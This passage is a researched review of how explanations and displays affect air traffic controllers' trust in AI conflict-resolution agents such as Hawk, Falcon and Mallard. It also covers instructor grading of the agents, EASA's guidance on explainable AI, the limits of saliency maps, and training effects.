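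This suggests that some unfamiliar advice would look wrong to any trained controller, regardless of individual style. The evidence is preliminary, and none of these studies measured whether a display changed what controllers did with an advisory.

### How Hawk and Falcon pick the relevant aircraft

Hawk, the simpler agent, follows rules that its developers based on training materials, instructors' comments and interviews with experts, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026). One set of rules keeps aircraft apart, and another is meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising level.

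Falcon searches for a safe plan that takes each aircraft to its agreed exit from the sector as efficiently as possible. It represents each aircraft's route as a series of waypoints and levels, and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm related to the genetic algorithm in ARTIMATION.

The display puts a box around a selected aircraft and coloured circles around the relevant traffic, the aircraft that limit what the selected one can safely do. A scrolling list shows the agent's recent instructions. The team chose these features after talking to controllers, who also look for the relevant traffic when they plan.

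Hawk treats an aircraft as relevant if it might lose separation with the selected aircraft. Hawk plans only its next instruction, so controllers had to infer any longer plan from the list of past instructions.

Falcon starts with the most efficient route for an aircraft entering the sector and identifies the aircraft relevant to that route. It then adds the aircraft relevant to those and optimises the whole group's plans together. For example, if aircraft A's best route conflicts with B's, and B's with C's, Falcon can treat C as relevant to A even if the two never come close, because moving B out of A's way might push B towards C. Magenta lines show the resulting plans.

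These markings give less information about the traffic than a solution space diagram, because they don't show which headings are safe. But unlike the diagram alone, they show which aircraft the software took into account.

### What the controllers noticed

The controllers watched each agent run a simulated sector and said what they were thinking. Hawk marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers saw that the faster aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots and concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching up with others. At that rate, a gap of 10 miles would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5, and an airliner at 480 knots covers 200 miles in that time.

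The circle around TomJet showed that Hawk had misjudged which traffic mattered. This was more specific than a vague impression of caution, and a developer could fix it. If the controllers had simply accepted or rejected Hawk's instructions, the researchers might have learned only that they disliked one of them.

Controllers also complained that Hawk left one aircraft, AKK8, on an assigned heading when they thought it could have returned to its own navigation. They called this "over controlling" and could not work out the reason. An acceptance count would have missed the problem because Hawk issued no advisory for them to reject. The display was little help because it showed which aircraft constrained AKK8 but not why Hawk had left it on that heading. Hawk does not plan beyond its next instruction, so there may have been no deliberate reason.

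Controllers generally found Hawk easier to interpret than Falcon. They liked seeing Falcon's complete plans, but one said the display was "a lot to interpret" because it also showed its plans for all the other flights. Procter and colleagues attribute the difference to Falcon's complexity. That is probably part of the reason, but Falcon's display also showed more information, and Hawk used techniques that controllers recognised. A complicated agent might be fairly easy to follow if its instructions looked familiar.

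Opinions also built up over time. One controller described becoming more negative each time an agent failed to make an early plan for a pair of aircraft. An experiment that treats every advisory as a separate decision can miss this, because controllers may respond differently to the same advisory depending on how good the previous ones were.

Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may still not trust a transparent and safe agent if it does not meet their standards. The display worked because it let controllers see what they were being asked to trust, though it would appear to have failed in a trial that counted acceptances.

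The researchers call their findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. They base their conclusion about trust on the controllers' comments, without a rating scale or a comparison with a plain radar screen. The controllers were free to discuss each marked aircraft, but a controller handling live traffic would have far less time to do so. Thinking aloud may also have encouraged them to look for faults they would normally have ignored.

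### How instructors graded the agents

NATS teaches and examines good controlling, so the standard is more definite than a few comments might suggest. Carvell and colleagues tested both agents on exercises from the five-month basic course for new trainees. For each assessment, an instructor watched three half-hour simulations and wrote a report on each. A certified assessor then gave the overall grades. The researchers left out radio communication and human factors.

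| | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling technique | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Handing over traffic as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Both agents failed on safety even though the assessors' comments record no loss of separation for either. Trainees learn to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. Suppose aircraft A has to climb through aircraft B's level before their paths cross. A controller could clear A all the way up and rely on it climbing fast enough. It is safer to stop A's climb 1,000 feet below B until the two have passed. The aircraft may stay legally separated either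 way, but only the second method still works if A climbs slowly or its radio fails.

This standard is stricter than staying outside a no-go zone. The solution space diagram shows a heading just outside the zone as safe, but that heading fails the instructors' test if it depends on the pilot turning promptly or the wind staying the same. A controller who rejects such an advisory may be applying what every trainee learns, and displaying the same zone will not resolve the objection.

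Falcon also lost marks for technique. According to Carvell and colleagues, it tended to seek highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable solutions that instructors teach. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that an optimiser's route can satisfy all the mathematical constraints but still look erratic to controllers, who expect standard flows and tidy headings, and be difficult to put into ordinary radio instructions. They offer this as an argument for their own design and did not test its effect on trust.

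Instructors agreed reasonably well about what good controlling looks like. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 simulations, some run by agents and some by human trainees. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.64. The instructors were about as consistent in grading the agents as in grading the trainees. They could still have disagreed about individual simulations, and people who teach at the same college might agree more than controllers from different countries.

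### Attitudes that controllers bring with them

Some of what controllers say about a display may reflect their general view of new technology. Vaiopoulos (2023), in *Interface design for human-automation collaboration in highly automated ATC environments*, showed a prototype to fifteen active controllers from the Maastricht centre. The prototype added visual explanations and interactive elements to the radar picture to clarify what automated agents were doing. The explanations let the controllers understand the automation's plans and the reasoning behind them.

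The controllers' ratings of the prototype correlated significantly with their attitudes to new technology. With fifteen people, a correlation usually has to be about 0.5 or stronger to reach significance, so the relationship was probably not trivial. A study that happens to recruit enthusiasts may make a display look better than it is. But the correlation does not prove that attitudes determined the ratings. Some controllers may be enthusiastic about technology because they find new displays easy to learn.

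The traffic in this evaluation did not move. A static scene can show whether people understand a drawing at all, and it takes little work to try before anyone builds a working system. It cannot show whether they could read the drawing while aircraft converged and pilots called, and Vaiopoulos recommends testing the interface in real time. In another Delft project, *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface*, only two professional controllers looked at a display that showed the constraints on merging traffic without recommending a solution. They were interested but had concerns.

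Controllers' attitudes may also depend on what a display can demonstrate. In *Design, evaluation and acceptance of a visual support tool*, Wiechers (2021) asked ten Dutch controllers to manage aircraft in holding patterns with and without a tool that predicted when each aircraft would reach the start of its approach. In surveys and interviews, how useful they found the tool depended mainly on whether they could see results, how good its output was and how relevant it was to their job. Colleagues' opinions also mattered. Participants tended to think that their colleagues viewed innovations differently than they did, so a controller could like a tool but expect others to resist it.

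The controllers in this study appreciated being involved before the tool was finished. That is encouraging for developers, but it makes their comments harder to interpret, because people may be kinder to a prototype they are helping to improve than to a finished product they have to use.

### Sound advice that goes against local practice

AWARE, a European project, tried to build software that solves conflicts roughly as controllers do, without copying any one controller. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera et al., 2026) describes rules drawn up with experts. The software ranks first the solutions that cause no later conflict and need no further instruction, then those that save fuel or distance, then those that change an aircraft's level as little as possible. It also checks that a solution would still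 work if the controller issued it 15 or 30 seconds late.

The team tried the software at the Malmö centre in November 2025. A window beside the aircraft's label showed the chosen solution, and controllers could click to accept or cancel it. Pérez-Castán and colleagues do not report how often controllers did either. They report interviews with nine controllers who worked in different kinds of airspace, for service providers from several countries or regions.

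Although experts had helped to write the rules, these controllers found that the software often did not suit how they worked. It could propose that two aircraft cross 7 miles apart, which is safe where the minimum is 5 but may go against local practice. The controllers said they would then feel obliged to watch the pair more closely, which would add to their work. They considered an extra 2 to 5 miles appropriate in en-route airspace, for a total of 7 to 10. The software classes any crossing within 10 miles horizontally and less than 1,000 feet vertically as a "situation of interest".

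Advice with a wider margin might solve this problem, but a "7 miles" label would not, because the controllers already understood the distance and objected to its consequences for them.

Other objections concerned information the software lacked. Neighbouring sectors may require different separations, and controllers follow informal arrangements for handing over traffic. An instruction that ignores these can solve one controller's conflict but create work for the next controller. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, a Delft thesis, similarly concludes that automation sharing airspace with controllers should observe the same agreements between sectors and be able to give the same instructions. AWARE's prototype could not give headings or change speeds, which its controllers usually tried before changing an aircraft's level.

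AWARE's controllers also wanted to try out solutions before issuing them and, when they were not too busy, to choose among several. TAPAS's controllers preferred to see one solution by default. Workload may partly explain the difference, since some of AWARE's controllers would accept a single solution in heavy traffic if they trusted the software. The AWARE group wanted explanations early enough to check them, such as why the software had chosen a change of level over a turn. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) used workshops with expert controllers to help decide how selective explanations should be, although the software it concerns handles only non-critical support tasks.

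### Personal style and professional standards

Strategic conformance concerns the individual controller's style. Professional standards are what controllers expect of any competent colleague, such as keeping aircraft separated, avoiding unnecessary instructions and delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed. Advice can meet these standards without matching a controller's style, and even advice that uses the controller's favourite manoeuvre can fail to meet them if it comes too late.

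Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, found a similar mixture of variety and common purpose when they observed British control rooms and talked to twelve controllers and several instructors. Controllers work in "watches", groups that share the same shifts, and different watches use tools and airspace slightly differently. But one controller said the goal was always to control as well as possible, and controllers considered it bad work not to hand over an aircraft as agreed.

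*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers take more shortcuts with an experienced colleague whose style they know, and work more cautiously and explicitly with someone unfamiliar. They can do this because they trust the training and testing that qualified the other person. This suggests that software need not imitate each controller, provided it has passed a comparable test and behaves predictably enough for people to learn what to expect from it. Neither agent had passed such a test in the gradings that Carvell and colleagues report.

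Personal habits, or at least familiarity, apparently still matter among controllers who share professional standards. In MUFASA, the non-conformal advisories came from colleagues at the same centre, so most of the advisories presumably met the local standard, yet controllers accepted them less often than their own solutions.

A preference that looks like a professional standard in one centre may be only a local custom. AWARE's controllers generally saw changes of level as more intrusive than turns, whereas earlier researchers found that controllers in Malmö tended to prefer changes of level. Software that followed the British training course exactly might therefore still annoy a controller in Sweden.

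With that caution, the distinction may help explain MAHALO's inconsistent results. British instructors assess whether instructions are timely, among other things, so the early optimised advice in Italy may have been better controlling than the late advice in Sweden, as well as closer to what the participants would have done. This interpretation is post hoc, since nobody graded MAHALO's advisories for professional quality.

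### What this means for non-conformal advice

If an advisory is sound but differs from what the controller would have done, showing its basis may help the controller confirm that it is safe, see which other aircraft it takes into account and recognise it as something a colleague might do. A good display should also make the controller less willing to accept a poor advisory. The developers then need to improve the software, as Hawk's did after an assessor pointed out aircraft that had missed their agreed levels. By the August test, every aircraft reached its level.

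Kent and colleagues try to build professional standards into their agent, Mallard, from the start. Mallard chooses from a library of techniques based on controllers' reasoning, so each instruction belongs to a recognisable type of solution. It is designed to simulate every plan before using it, including a case where the aircraft get no further instructions for 15 minutes. This is close to a mechanical test of whether separation is ensured. In preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers, Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning, but it is meant for future airspace with fixed parallel lanes, where there are far fewer possible solutions.

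This approach needs no record of each controller's habits, and two colleagues working together would get the same advice. It might also reduce the need for explanation, because controllers can infer the reason for a familiar technique. However, software confined to accepted techniques could miss better ones.

Accepted practice can be wrong. The Dutch controllers whom Wiechers interviewed assumed that a loop of a holding pattern takes four minutes when they estimated when to call an aircraft out of it. Past flight data showed that a loop often took six or seven minutes and that wind changed the timing considerably. Correct advice based on the real figures would sometimes have looked strange to the whole group. The tool sensibly showed how early or late an aircraft would be if it turned at a given point, so controllers could compare the prediction with what happened.

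Controllers see the appeal of advice that goes beyond their own view of the traffic. In Procter's *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (Stuff, 2026), one points out that an AI agent can consider a flight's whole path, while a controller handles only one sector. Another is interested in suggestions from an agent "if it can demonstrate to me why that's a good idea", which a map of safe headings cannot do when the benefit is two sectors away.

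To find out how much each kind of mismatch matters, researchers could ask instructors to grade a set of advisories without knowing where they came from. The researchers would then record controllers' own solutions before asking them to accept or reject the same advisories in live simulations, with and without an explanation. If explanations raised acceptance only for the advisories instructors had graded well, the display would be helping controllers tell good unfamiliar advice from bad.

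## Explanations for training, approval and later review

A controller has little time to read an explanation while two aircraft are converging, but a trainee, regulator or accident investigator has plenty. Users in TAPAS valued explanations mainly while they were learning the system, and ARTIMATION's researchers would reserve them for training and planning. Detailed explanations may therefore be more useful before and after live control than during it.

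This is plausible, but so far it rests mostly on opinion. One experiment that used the solution space diagram to train novices had mixed results, and the newest tools for replaying or explaining decisions have not been tested with controllers. Training also cannot replace everything on the screen. It can teach a controller that a program tends to suggest short detours, but not that the program has just received a wrong position for an aircraft.

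### Training novices with the diagram

In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) tested whether novices who learn with the diagram think differently about conflicts after it is removed. Sixteen aerospace students at Delft took part on two half-days, with a day in between. The researchers used a questionnaire and a short test to divide them into two groups of similar ability.

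In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control Novices in Conflict Detection*, by Borst, Visser and colleagues, both groups heard a half-hour lecture on five types of conflict and the best practice for each. When two aircraft cross at different speeds, for example, the slower one should give way, normally by passing behind the faster one. One group also learned to read the diagram and used it throughout the first day. The other group received the same cues as spoken tips.

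The diagram can show the trainee why such a rule works. Suppose aircraft A flies west at 200 knots and aircraft B flies north at 280, and they are 20 miles apart on a collision course. A can pass behind B by turning 39 degrees left. If A turned right instead, it would have to turn about 81 degrees, until it was almost parallel to B, because it is too slow to cross in front. On the diagram, the no-go zone covers all the headings in between.

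On the second day, the diagram group reviewed some still pictures with the diagram and then practised for almost an hour on an ordinary radar display. Both groups took the final test on that display, with five 90-second scenes that each had a third aircraft near the conflict. In two of the scenes, the third aircraft made the standard solution unsuitable. The researchers excluded one outlier from each group, leaving seven people in each.

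Everyone kept the aircraft more than 6 miles apart. The groups trained with and without the diagram did not differ significantly in how well or how quickly they recognised conflicts and chose solutions. In the right-angle scene where the standard rule failed, three of the seven people trained without the diagram chose the wrong solution, compared with one of the seven trained with it.

The diagram group added significantly fewer miles to the aircraft's routes in four of the five scenes. The difference was clearest in the overtaking scene, where the reported test statistic implies that the person trained with the diagram did better in 48 of the 49 possible pairings between the groups. The other three p-values lay between .035 and .048 and would not be significant after correction for five comparisons. Some of the saving came after the conflict was over, because people in the other group waited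 longer to send aircraft back on course or never did. In one scene, several people in the diagram group turned aircraft back too early.

The researchers also asked the students to think aloud and classified their reasoning. Students trained with the diagram weighed possible solutions against wider goals, such as keeping routes short and avoiding new conflicts, in 11 of 35 trials, compared with 4 of 35 for the other group. The transcribers did not know each student's group, but nobody checked the classification independently, and it depended on how clearly the students described their thoughts.

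This looks like some evidence of insight, but the diagram group also tended to respond more slowly, and Borst and colleagues acknowledge that losing the diagram may have confused its members. Slower, more careful reasoning is good in a beginner, but experienced controllers try to keep their mental workload down.

The students did not fail without the diagram. But they had almost an hour to adjust before the test, and the published results cover only the final scenes, so they would not include any drop in performance just after the researchers removed the diagram. Two half-days also provide little evidence about a profession whose training can take four years.

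The experiment gave participants no automated advice, so it did not test whether training helps people judge unfamiliar advisories. A trainee who understands why a slow aircraft cannot cross in front of a fast one might reject a bad advisory more readily.

### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants AI systems to be explainable before, during and after live use. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) summarises EASA's guidance as covering three audiences. The right-hand column applies this to an advisory that turns aircraft A.

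| Audience | What an explanation might include |
|---|---|
| Developers | Which kinds of traffic lead the program to choose poor turns |
| Controllers using the tool | A will pass 7 miles behind B without causing a new conflict |
| Organisations reviewing and maintaining it | The positions the program received, the turn it proposed and what the controller did |

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) writes that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". The paper does not specify a format or a maximum reading time, so an advisory that the controller has perhaps 30 seconds to judge could include a short statement of the consequences, with the details available elsewhere.

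EASA's expectations about the human role may be harder to meet. It calls for a clear and workable role, including training, alerts and the ability to override the system, and warns that merely putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A developer whose safety argument assumes that controllers will catch bad advisories should therefore have evidence that they can do so in the time available. In the earlier Delft experiment with faulty position data, participants often accepted the faulty advice. Providing an explanation would do little to support such an argument if controllers usually don't read it.

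EASA's requirements depend on how much authority the software has. A tool that helps a controller decide is Level 1. Software that makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight is Level 2, and software that needs little or no human intervention in real time is Level 3. TAPAS numbered its levels differently, and its level 3 is closer to EASA's Level 2.

The detailed aviation rules are still proposals. EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2, Issue 2 of its *Concept Paper*, dates from March 2024. In June 2026 it proposed Issue 03, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning, the method behind the TAPAS software. EASA (2026) invited comments until August 12.

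A separate proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn general principles into detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA published it in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal would connect the general framework to existing aviation regulations, as EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA's plan for this work lists the regulations on air traffic management and controllers' licences, so it could eventually affect controllers' training as well as their tools.

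### Replaying the software's decisions

Mallard, the agent that Kent and colleagues described in January 2026, has separate displays for live work and for study afterwards. The live display shows each aircraft's planned path, where the next instructions will come and any suggested solutions to conflicts. It leaves out Mallard's reasoning because the designers think it would overload controllers during routine work, although controllers could still ask for it.

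The more detailed display includes a history of conflicts that controllers can replay step by step. For each conflict, the history shows how Mallard classified it, which strategy Mallard chose and how this changed the aircraft's plans. In one example, an aircraft will descend through another's level in about 13 minutes, when the two will be too close horizontally. The controller can move along a timeline to watch the problem develop.

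Mallard's method makes such a record fairly easy to produce. It classifies each conflict by whether the aircraft are climbing or descending, the angle between their paths and their relative speed, then tries strategies in ranked order. For two aircraft meeting head-on at the same level, the first strategy is to move both to the same side of their own routes. The outer lanes are 7 miles apart, and navigation equipment should keep each aircraft within a mile of its lane, which leaves the required 5 miles between them.

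Mallard simulates the whole sector with the change in place. If the change creates another conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too. It allows up to three solutions in a row before it goes back and tries a different strategy. It stops at the first plan that is safe for every aircraft.

A reviewer could therefore see the steps the program actually took. This is an advantage over the decision tree in TAPAS's first prototype, which only imitated the program it was explaining. But the history would not show that the chosen solution was the best, because Mallard does not compare all the safe plans. It prefers a sideways move to a descent because of the ranking, which the designers drew up with advice from controllers.

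An investigator reviewing a decision afterwards can also compare the forecast with where the aircraft actually went, which a controller cannot do while deciding. If B was 5 miles from where the program placed it, the history might show that the choice was sensible but based on bad data. The developers would then need to fix the data rather than the ranking.

Kent and colleagues also want controllers to suggest alternatives while they watch Mallard's solutions. If most controllers objected to the same strategy, the developers could change its rank. If their objections varied, that would suggest that they differ in personal style. The team has built prototypes of both displays but has not yet tested with controllers how well they work.

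### What a saliency map can explain

Learned programs do not usually have a ranked list that a person can read. Mehmeti and colleagues tried to explain one such program with a saliency map, which estimates how much each piece of input affects the program's output. They tested it on a much simpler problem than air traffic control. A single simulated aircraft had to cross a 40-mile-wide square without entering a circular no-fly zone with a 5-mile radius in the middle.

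At each step, the program could turn the aircraft 5 degrees left or right or keep it on course. Its neural network received six numbers: the aircraft's two position coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. As in TAPAS's first prototype, the network gave each possible action a score, called a Q-value.

To make the map, the researchers take the highest score and calculate how sharply it would change if each input changed slightly:

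saliency of an input = |∂Q_max / ∂input|

Mehmeti and colleagues scale the results and draw them as bars. In the flight they describe, the bars for the no-fly zone were tallest as the aircraft passed near it, and the bar for the target was tallest towards the end. They interpret this as a shift in priority from avoiding the zone to reaching the target.

That interpretation is too strong, because the map measures what affects the best action's score rather than what makes that action better than the alternatives. Suppose the scores are 50 for turning left, 48 for going straight and 45 for turning right. If moving the target one mile farther away lowered all three scores by 10, distance would get a tall bar, even though left would still have the highest score. If moving the zone by a mile lowered only the score for left, by 3, the zone would get a shorter bar, even though the program would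 now choose to go straight. The bar heights also depend on the units, since a one-degree change of heading and a one-mile change of position are not naturally comparable.

The zone's bars have another problem. As Mehmeti and colleagues describe the task, the zone is always in the same place, so the network had no examples to learn from of what happens when the zone moves. Its sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may therefore mean little.

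For a real conflict, a saliency map might show a controller that B's position had a large effect on the advice to turn A. The controller would probably know that already, and the bars would not show whether the turn was safe, how far apart the aircraft would pass or why turning B was worse. A developer might find the bars more useful. If the bar for B stayed near zero while A flew straight towards B, the program might be ignoring B.

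Mehmeti and colleagues write that such maps can increase trust, but no controllers took part in their study. There were no advisories to accept or reject, and the simulation contained only one aircraft. The study shows that researchers can draw the bars, but it did not test whether the bars make advice more acceptable. The team plans to add counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the decision. An explanation such as "The program would have turned B if C had been 10 miles farther away" would be closer to what a controller might want to know.

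### Copying the tool

Trainees who learn with a tool may copy it before they develop strategies of their own. Even with the solution space diagram, which does not recommend a solution, a trainee can move the aircraft's velocity line out of the shaded zone without asking why the zone is there. Borst and colleagues warn that this can lead to poor choices, such as sending a slow aircraft in front of a fast one. They also cite a six-month study in which students operated a simulated industrial process. Some of those who used an ecological display learned only superficially and came to depend on it.

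The Delft experiment reduced this risk by teaching everyone best practices and asking the students to explain their decisions. Its results may not apply to a trainee left alone with the diagram, and may apply even less to one who is given finished solutions. In ARTIMATION, students were the group most likely to doubt their own solution when it differed from the program's.

Copying would also make acceptance tests misleading. A controller who learned to solve conflicts from the program would later find its advice familiar, so advice that was non-conformal for today's controllers would be conformal for the next generation. Acceptance would rise even if the program's solutions were poor and controllers understood them no better.

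Instructors could ask trainees to choose a solution before showing them the program's, then use a replay to discuss the difference. They could also remove the tool regularly, as the Delft researchers did once. Training already includes unexpected disturbances to stop trainees from relying on one trick, and faulty advisories could be among them.

### Trust after a failure

Controllers may lose the trust they built in training after the first serious failure in service. Valle and colleagues made a similar point about trust in general after the TAPAS trials, but none of the studies of conflict advisories described here followed controllers through a failure in real operations.

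Training that shows only successful advice would probably make a later failure more of a shock. Trainees who have seen the program fail and know which conditions cause it might respond to a later failure by distrusting it in those conditions, without rejecting everything it proposes. A replay could help after a real failure too, by showing whether the cause was a late position report or a flaw that could recur in any conflict. It might also convince controllers, with good reason, to stop using the tool.

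Researchers could test this by training two groups with the same program, but giving only one group detailed explanations and examples of failure. Both groups would then experience a new failure in the simulator. Researchers would measure how well each group distinguished good advice from bad over the following weeks, because a group that quickly went back to accepting all advice would have regained its trust without learning from the failure.
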